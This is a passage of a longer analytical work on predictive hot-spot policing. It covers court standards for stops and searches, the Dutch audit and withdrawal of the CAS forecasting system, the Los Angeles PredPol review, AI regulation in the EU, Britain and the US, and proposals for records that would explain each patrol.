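A rule in software is easier to check than an officer's private dislike of an estate. It works the same way on every street, and an auditor can read it or test it on past data. So moving discretion from officers to data scientists could make policing less arbitrary, as long as people outside the data science team can examine their choices.

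At the Dutch station, nobody outside the intelligence department could examine choices such as Louisa and Ben's attempt to keep officers from getting bored. A patrol officer who picked a street out of boredom would at least know why she was there. The officers who followed the slide had less discretion than before, but the choice of street was no less arbitrary, and they could not have explained it to a resident who asked.

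## What police must justify to citizens, courts and auditors

Police who act on a hot-spot forecast may have to explain themselves to several groups. Residents can ask why police cars keep passing their homes, and people who are stopped can ask why an officer stopped them. Judges can ask whether the law allowed the stop. Auditors can ask how the police know that the software works, and members of parliament can ask why the police kept using it. Each group needs different information, and a forecast shown as a red square on a map contains almost none of it.

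### What a judge needs to know about a stop

In the United States, an officer may briefly stop someone if she has reasonable suspicion. Since *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), this has meant she must be able to point to specific facts suggesting that this particular person is involved in a crime. She needs less evidence than for an arrest, but more than a hunch. A judge reviewing the stop considers everything she knew at the time as a whole.

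A forecast fits this test badly because it applies equally to everyone on the street. The leading case on similar facts is *Illinois v. Wardlow* (2000). Officers were driving through a part of Chicago known for heavy drug dealing when Sam Wardlow saw them and ran. They caught him and found a handgun in his bag. The Supreme Court upheld the stop by five votes to four, holding that a person's presence in an area of expected crime, "standing alone, is not enough" for suspicion, but that officers could consider it together with his unprovoked flight.

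The American law professor Andrew Ferguson applied this reasoning to forecasts in *Predictive Policing and Reasonable Suspicion* (2012). He expected courts to accept a forecast as one factor among several, much like a tip or a high-crime area, and argued that an officer should also have seen something that fits the forecast. A forecast is more precise than the label "high-crime area" because it is limited to one type of crime, a small place and a set period. A forecast of burglary between noon and four therefore does not support a drug search at nine in the evening. In *Policing Predictive Policing* (2017), Ferguson points out that fairly rigorous research supported the early forecasts of property crime, but that police then extended the method to violent crime without equivalent studies.

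The plasterer's case shows how little a forecast adds when an officer has seen nothing suspicious. In the following example, one person in 10,000 on a flagged street is there to break in, compared with one in 50,000 on an ordinary street. Burglars are 50 times as likely as other people to walk slowly past the houses looking in at the windows, and 5,000 times as likely to try three front doors in a row. (All of these figures are invented.) Multiplying the odds gives the chance that the person is a burglar:

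| What the officer sees | Ordinary street | Flagged street |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing suspicious | 0.002% | 0.01% |
| A man looking in at windows | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| A man trying three front doors | 9% | 33% |

The plasterer belongs in the top row, since carrying a bag of tools from a van is normal for someone who works on houses. The forecast makes him five times as likely to be a burglar, but 9,999 of every 10,000 people like him are innocent. Under *Wardlow*, the officer could not stop him. She could almost certainly stop the man trying front doors, whichever street he was on. American courts set no percentage for reasonable suspicion, but the middle row suggests that a forecast will rarely be enough to justify a stop when the other evidence is weak.

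A judge who wanted to use the figure of five would need to know where it came from. The prosecutor should be able to show how often forecasts for this crime, district and time of day came true. The defence should be able to find out whether the forecast already included the "recent burglaries" that the officer gives as a separate reason, because otherwise the judge might count them twice. Both sides also need to know whether the software or an intelligence officer picked the street.

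Dutch law sets a similar limit. In written questions and answers (El Abassi and Van Weel, 2026), a member of parliament asked how many people the police had checked solely because of a risk area or score. The justice minister gave no number, but replied that a check on an individual needs its own legal basis and cannot rest on a risk score alone, so there had always been a concrete reason. His answer describes what the law requires, but without records of why officers made each check, nobody can tell how often they complied.

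A court can also end its inquiry too early once it learns that a person made the decision. According to the Blavatnik School of Government's *The Netherlands* (2026), an overview of AI in Dutch criminal justice, a court upheld a vehicle stop based on number-plate recognition because human authorities had made the relevant decisions. A judge who applied this reasoning to the plasterer could uphold his stop because an officer decided to make it, even though her only reason was the red square. Dutch courts have been stricter about facial recognition and do not accept a match alone as sufficient evidence.

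### The argument over hot spots in *Curry*

In *United States v. Curry* (2020), judges on the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit argued about predictive policing. One evening in 2017, police in Richmond, Virginia, were patrolling around a public housing estate after several recent shootings there. They heard gunfire, arrived in about 35 seconds and saw a few men walking across a field. They had no description of the gunman. They shone torches on the men and told them to lift their shirts to show they had no weapons. Billy Curry did not fully comply, and after a struggle the officers found a revolver.

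The full court ruled, by nine votes to six, that the stop violated the constitution. The majority accepted that police can sometimes stop people without individual suspicion in an emergency, for example by closing off the escape route from a known crime. But these officers had nothing to connect Curry with the shots and had not narrowed their search in a comparable way.

Judge Wilkinson, who dissented, called the decision a "gut-punch" to predictive policing. The police had put officers where they expected violence, and he saw little point in doing so if the officers could not act when it happened. He feared that people in poor and violent neighbourhoods would lose protection, while richer people could buy their own. Chief Judge Gregory replied that residents of such neighbourhoods have also long suffered from police who treat them as suspects. Judge Thacker doubted that predictive policing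 was either effective or fair, since a program's results depend on the quality of its data.

Wilkinson's argument supports sending the patrol, which arrived within a minute and could look for the wounded, question witnesses and watch the men in the field. But the patrol's location gave the officers no reason to think that Curry, rather than someone else in the area, had fired the shots. The majority did not rule on any forecasting software, so *Curry* leaves open how much a forecast can add when an officer has also seen something suspicious.

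### Searches in England and Wales

Under the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, an officer in England and Wales may search the plasterer if she has reasonable grounds to suspect that she will find certain items, including stolen goods and burglary tools. Code A, the official code of practice on these searches, requires her suspicion to be genuine and to have an objective basis. Before the search, she must tell him what she is looking for and why. She must normally also make a record, and he can ask for a copy.

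The code encourages police to target searches at areas with specific crime problems, but an officer still needs grounds for searching each person. A forecast that burglary is likely on a street gives her no reason to expect burglary tools in a particular man's bag.

A forecast could matter much more under section 60 of the Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994. An inspector who reasonably believes that serious violence may take place in an area can authorise officers to search anyone there for weapons, for up to 24 hours at first, even if they suspect nobody in particular. If a forecast of violence influenced this decision, the inspector would need to know what the forecast was based on. A fight the night before and threats of revenge would be a good reason to use a temporary power, but a cell that has been red all year because of its long-term average would be a poor one, because that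 average doesn't show that the risk is temporarily higher.

### How Dutch auditors tested CAS

Courts examine one stop at a time, and only if someone brings a case, but auditors can examine the whole system. The Netherlands Court of Audit, an independent body that checks the work of the Dutch government, tested CAS and eight other government algorithms against a list of basic requirements. *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) reports that three met all the requirements and six, including CAS, did not.

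The full Dutch report, the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), found that the police had not checked CAS for bias, meaning systematic errors that affect particular groups, or assessed its effect on privacy. They had collected more data than they needed, including data on nationality, although they did not use these in the calculations. They could not show that only the right staff had access to the algorithm and its data. The auditors also want organisations to record every change to an algorithm's code, so that someone can later trace who made a mistake.

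The auditors could not know whether CAS discriminated, because nobody had checked it for bias. They wrote that if the historical data contained bias, for example because police had checked some neighbourhoods more intensively, the forecasts would probably contain it too. A later report by the Dutch news agency ANP, carried by the news site Welingelichte Kringen, left out the "if" and made it sound as though the auditors had established bias.

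The auditors had access to the models and found they could explain them in outline, so opacity was not what held them back. The Algemene Rekenkamer distinguishes technical transparency (explaining how an algorithm works) from procedural transparency (accounting for how an organisation developed it and what the results were). Auditors need technical transparency. Research cited in the report found that citizens care less about technical details and mainly want to know about privacy, human control and why the government uses the algorithm.

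Others outside the police could follow the code as well. The then justice minister said in answers to questions in June 2022 that the justice inspectorate had looked at the code in 2021 and called it clear (Mutluer, Van Baarle and Yeşilgöz-Zegerius, 2022). The police also published an outline of the program and its variables in 2021. But a resident of Parkweg could not have learned from either why her street was red.

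The minister also defended the police's decision to keep using CAS. She said the auditors had rated 23 of its safeguards as fully effective, and most of the others were checks that the police had carried out but not properly recorded. This defence is weaker than it sounds, because if nobody wrote down a test of CAS, an auditor cannot find out what was tested, what the test found or whether anyone fixed any problems.

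A second exchange between Mutluer, Van Baarle and Yeşilgöz-Zegerius (2022), in November, concerned privacy law. The minister argued that the auditors had used the wrong law, because police data falls under the Police Data Act rather than the general European privacy rules. This is a fair objection to the audit's legal basis, but she could not say what result the right law would have produced. The police had concluded that CAS did not need a privacy assessment under the Police Data Act, partly because its results could not be traced to individuals. They still agreed to carry out some form of impact assessment, and the Algorithm Register later listed one on human rights.

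Her answers left important questions open. In June, the members of parliament asked whether a person always checked the forecasts and always had the final say. She described a weekly process in which staff assessed the forecasts for relevance and accuracy, but answered neither question. In November, they asked whether the output could be traced to individuals after an information specialist had added to it. She replied that CAS itself did not identify anyone and that the police had other systems for that. But officers saw the output with these additions, as on the slide where Louisa had put a suspect.

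By then, 160 local teams used CAS for home burglary and 71 used it for nuisance by young people. The minister said the police relied mainly on reports from the public so that their own patrols would not drive later forecasts. This precaution is sensible, but it works better for burglary because a burgled family will usually call the police whoever the burglar was. A neighbour's decision to call about teenagers on a bench may depend on what she thinks of them. The minister acknowledged that reports from the public could contain unintended bias.

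### Why the police withdrew CAS

The police withdrew CAS three years later, saying that its practical value was unclear because it lacked unambiguous goals and measurable criteria for success, Welingelichte Kringen reports. The auditors had stressed different problems. In his answers of 30 March 2026, Van Weel added that the criteria for CAS no longer met current standards and that fixing its shortcomings would take more effort than it was worth. He said the police had received concerns about discrimination, including from Amnesty International, but no indication that it had occurred.

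Van Weel also said that CAS had made a positive contribution in several teams. Without measurable criteria, it is hard to know whether he is right.

He pointed out that the results of prevention are generally hard to measure. That is true of a single patrol, but the police could have set a testable goal. For example, they could have required red cells to contain more burglaries than the same number of cells chosen by local sergeants, and ended the project after two years if they did not. They could also have withheld forecasts from some areas for a time, as researchers did in Pittsburgh, to see whether patrols made a difference. The problem extends beyond CAS. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Little insight into effectiveness of over euro 3 billion of police spending* (June 2026) reported that the police do not record the outcomes of investigations they launch themselves.

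The police seem to have phased out CAS over about two weeks in December 2025. According to the Algorithm Register, they decided to phase it out from 1 December, and the entry gives December 2025 as the end date. Welingelichte Kringen reports that they used it until the middle of that month. The public learned of the phase-out mainly from press reports in late February 2026, and the minister answered questions about it at the end of March. These later dates could give the impression that CAS was still in use in 2026.

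The police have archived the data, code and documentation and will destroy them after five years. Drimble's *Heeft elk veiligheidsprobleem wel een AI-oplossing nodig?* (2026) reports that the investigative outlet Follow the Money has requested the underlying documents. The archive could show how CAS calculated a score, but reconstructing a particular patrol would also require the briefing slides and a record of what intelligence officers changed.

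### The Los Angeles review

The Dutch auditors mostly examined safeguards around the software, while the inspector general in Los Angeles looked at what officers did with it. The inspector general works for the civilian commission that oversees the city's police. His March 2019 review of PredPol and other data-driven programmes tried to establish the "dosage", the police's term for the time officers spent in the flagged boxes.

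*Illusion of AI neutrality* (Butt, 2026) summarises a review that could not obtain a reliable figure for the time officers spent in the forecast boxes. Officers entered their own hours in one computer system, while another used the location of their cars, and the two totals often differed widely. Most boxes had very few visits, and the visits were short. Time in the boxes rose by 41% from 2017 to 2018, while vehicle-related crime fell by 3%.

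The review supports the criticism that, after years of use, the police could not show whether PredPol worked. It does not establish that the extra patrols achieved almost nothing, because vehicle crime might have risen by 10% without them, or fallen by 3% anyway, and the review had no comparison area to show which. Even the 41% is uncertain, since the two systems disagreed about how long officers had been there.

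The police stopped using PredPol about a year later. Butt notes that this followed the review, but the chief of police attributed it to the budget shortfall caused by the pandemic. In both Los Angeles and the Netherlands, outsiders had criticised the system well before the police gave it up, and its value was still unproven when they did.

### What the EU AI Act covers

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned software that assesses a person's risk of committing a crime solely on the basis of profiling or personality traits. A hot-spot forecast generally falls outside this ban because it scores a place, not a person. The European Commission takes the same view in its 2025 guidelines, unless someone uses the forecast to assess particular people. If software gave every resident of Parkweg a higher personal risk score because the forecast marked the street as a hot spot, the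 ban could apply.

CAS came fairly close to this line without crossing it. Its later version used facts about individuals, counting known suspects who lived near a cell, but it still scored the cell. A forecast led Louisa to make a man a target by putting him on a slide, but she had found him in a police database herself. The Act bans certain predictions by software, so it probably would not have covered her choice, although other laws on police data would.

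The Act's second level of control covers "high-risk" systems. Van Weel told parliament that this level includes systems intended to predict crimes or reoffending, but the Act's own list is narrower. For police, it covers assessments of a person's risk of offending, reoffending or becoming a victim, and several other uses that concern individuals or evidence. A forecast that covers only places does not clearly fit any of these uses. Courts have not had occasion to settle this because the duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet.

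If the Act's requirements for high-risk systems applied to a system like CAS, they would address many of the auditors' complaints. They cover risk management, suitable data, technical documentation, human oversight and automatic logs of the system's operation. Jorgensen and colleagues note that critics object to the Act's exceptions for law enforcement as broad enough to permit much of what it appears to restrict. For place forecasts, the Act's definitions may leave a bigger gap than its exceptions.

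These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the amendments took effect on 27 July and moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, including those by police.

The Dutch city of Heerlen may soon provide a test case. It has received €5 million from the EU for Pulse-Twin, which is meant to forecast crime from police data, official statistics and information from community organisations, according to Security.NL's *Gemeente Heerlen wil met AI criminaliteit in de stad gaan voorspellen*. The city plans to have a first version by the end of 2026 and to try it in a closed group until spring 2028, so full use would begin after the high-risk duties start. If Pulse-Twin forecasts only places, the city could argue that those duties do not apply. Amnesty International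 already wants the city to stop the project because of the risk of ethnic profiling.

### British and American rules

Britain is outside the EU and has no equivalent law. Central government departments must publish a record of the algorithms they use, but police forces need not. Jorgensen and colleagues found that only two police records had appeared by 2025. The government is now developing a crime map for England and Wales. A government department might have to describe the map's software publicly, but a police force that sends cars to a street because of the map would not have to explain how it uses it.

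The National Police Chiefs' Council's 2025 guidance tells forces to work out which groups an AI system could affect differently. Jorgensen and colleagues object that the guidance gives little advice on how to evaluate this, and that forces rarely carry out such evaluations or share them.

An April 2025 White House memorandum requires US federal agencies to test and assess AI whose use could have serious consequences for people. It does not bind city police departments, the main users of hot-spot forecasts. These departments answer mostly to courts, city councils and local oversight bodies, so the rules vary from place to place. Santa Cruz, California, an early user of PredPol, banned predictive policing in 2020.

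A 2025 California law requires police officers to disclose when they used AI to help write a report, and requires the department to keep the first draft for as long as the final report. A defence lawyer can then compare what the software wrote with what the officer signed. The law covers the report about a stop but not the forecast that sent the officer to the street, although a lawyer could learn just as much by comparing the forecast with the briefing slide.

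### Records that would explain a patrol

A record of the whole chain would have to start before the patrol and continue after it. For the stop on Parkweg, it would need five parts:

| Record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The forecast, the date of its data and the model version | Whether the software flagged Parkweg, and for which crime and hours |
| The intelligence officer's changes | Whether she added the street, removed others or named a suspect |
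| The order | Who sent the patrol, for how long and what the officer was supposed to do there |
| The officer's reasons | What she saw before she stopped the plasterer |
| The result | What she found, whether anyone complained and which crimes people later reported |

The model version matters because the software rebuilt CAS every week. A street scored in May and an identical street scored in June could receive different scores because the weights had changed. An auditor with the right version and data could run the forecast again, then remove one variable to see whether Parkweg would still be red. Old versions are easy to store, since the weights of a logistic regression take up less space than a photograph.

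The five parts also need a shared reference number. A force might keep its forecasts, slides and stop records in three separate systems and still be unable to say which forecast led to which stop. With a shared number, the plasterer's lawyer could trace the stop back to the slide and the map.

Police should write down their reasons before they know the outcome. An officer who finds a crowbar in someone's bag may remember him as having looked more suspicious than he did. The crowbar cannot make an unlawful stop lawful, because a judge considers what the officer knew beforehand. Similarly, an intelligence officer who explains her choice after a burglary might make a guess sound like a prediction.

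Different people need to see different parts of this. The plasterer needs to know why the officer stopped him and whether she was there because of a forecast. A judge needs the full record of that one stop. Auditors need a large sample that includes cells the software did not flag, since otherwise they cannot tell whether its choices were better than chance. Parliament mainly needs totals and a fair comparison. The police have a good reason to keep current forecasts secret, because burglars could use them to avoid patrols. That reason largely disappears once the forecast period is over, so the police could tell a resident how many weeks her street was flagged last year.

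### The cost of keeping records

Officers can reasonably object that all this takes time. Pittsburgh's patrols made about 24,000 visits to hot spots in a year. One extra minute of writing per visit would have taken 400 hours. Five minutes would have taken 2,000 hours, or more than 80 hours for each of the 24 violent crimes the patrols prevented.

The British government accepted a similar objection in 2025. The law had required police to log a justification whenever they looked up or disclosed personal data in an automated system. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 removed this requirement, which the government expected to save about 1.5 million police hours a year. The government also argued that the entries were of little use in catching misconduct, since an officer who looks up a former partner is unlikely to give the real reason. The systems still automatically record who looked at what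 and when.

The same division could work for forecasts. The software can store the map, the model version and the order automatically. A patrol officer would write a sentence only when she stopped someone or decided not to follow the order. British officers already have to record searches. An intelligence officer makes far fewer decisions than a patrol makes visits, and each decision affects more people, so it is more reasonable to ask her to explain each one in writing.

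A more serious objection is that supervisors can use the records to monitor officers. A location log kept to test a forecast also shows where an officer ate lunch, how long she spoke to a shopkeeper and whether she visited her union representative. If her supervisor used the log to rank officers by how many forecast hot spots they visited, she would have a strong reason to drive through as many as possible.

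Figures in The Markup's *Predictive policing software terrible at predicting crimes* (2023) show how such a ranking could go wrong. Its reporters asked 38 police departments for data on where officers had patrolled, and only Plainfield, New Jersey, supplied more than a day's worth. Officers there reported visiting 129 of the 23,760 places the software had flagged. So few of the forecasts came true that the officers had missed very little. The department therefore had more reason to question the software than to discipline the officers, though a supervisor might see the low number of visits as widespread disobedience.

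A police force could reduce this risk by removing officers' names from the data it uses to test forecasts, and by looking up an officer's records only after a complaint, a contested stop or specific evidence of misconduct. It should also let officers see their own records. The third officer to stop the teenager on Parkweg could then show that a manager had sent her there and that nobody had told her about the first two stops.
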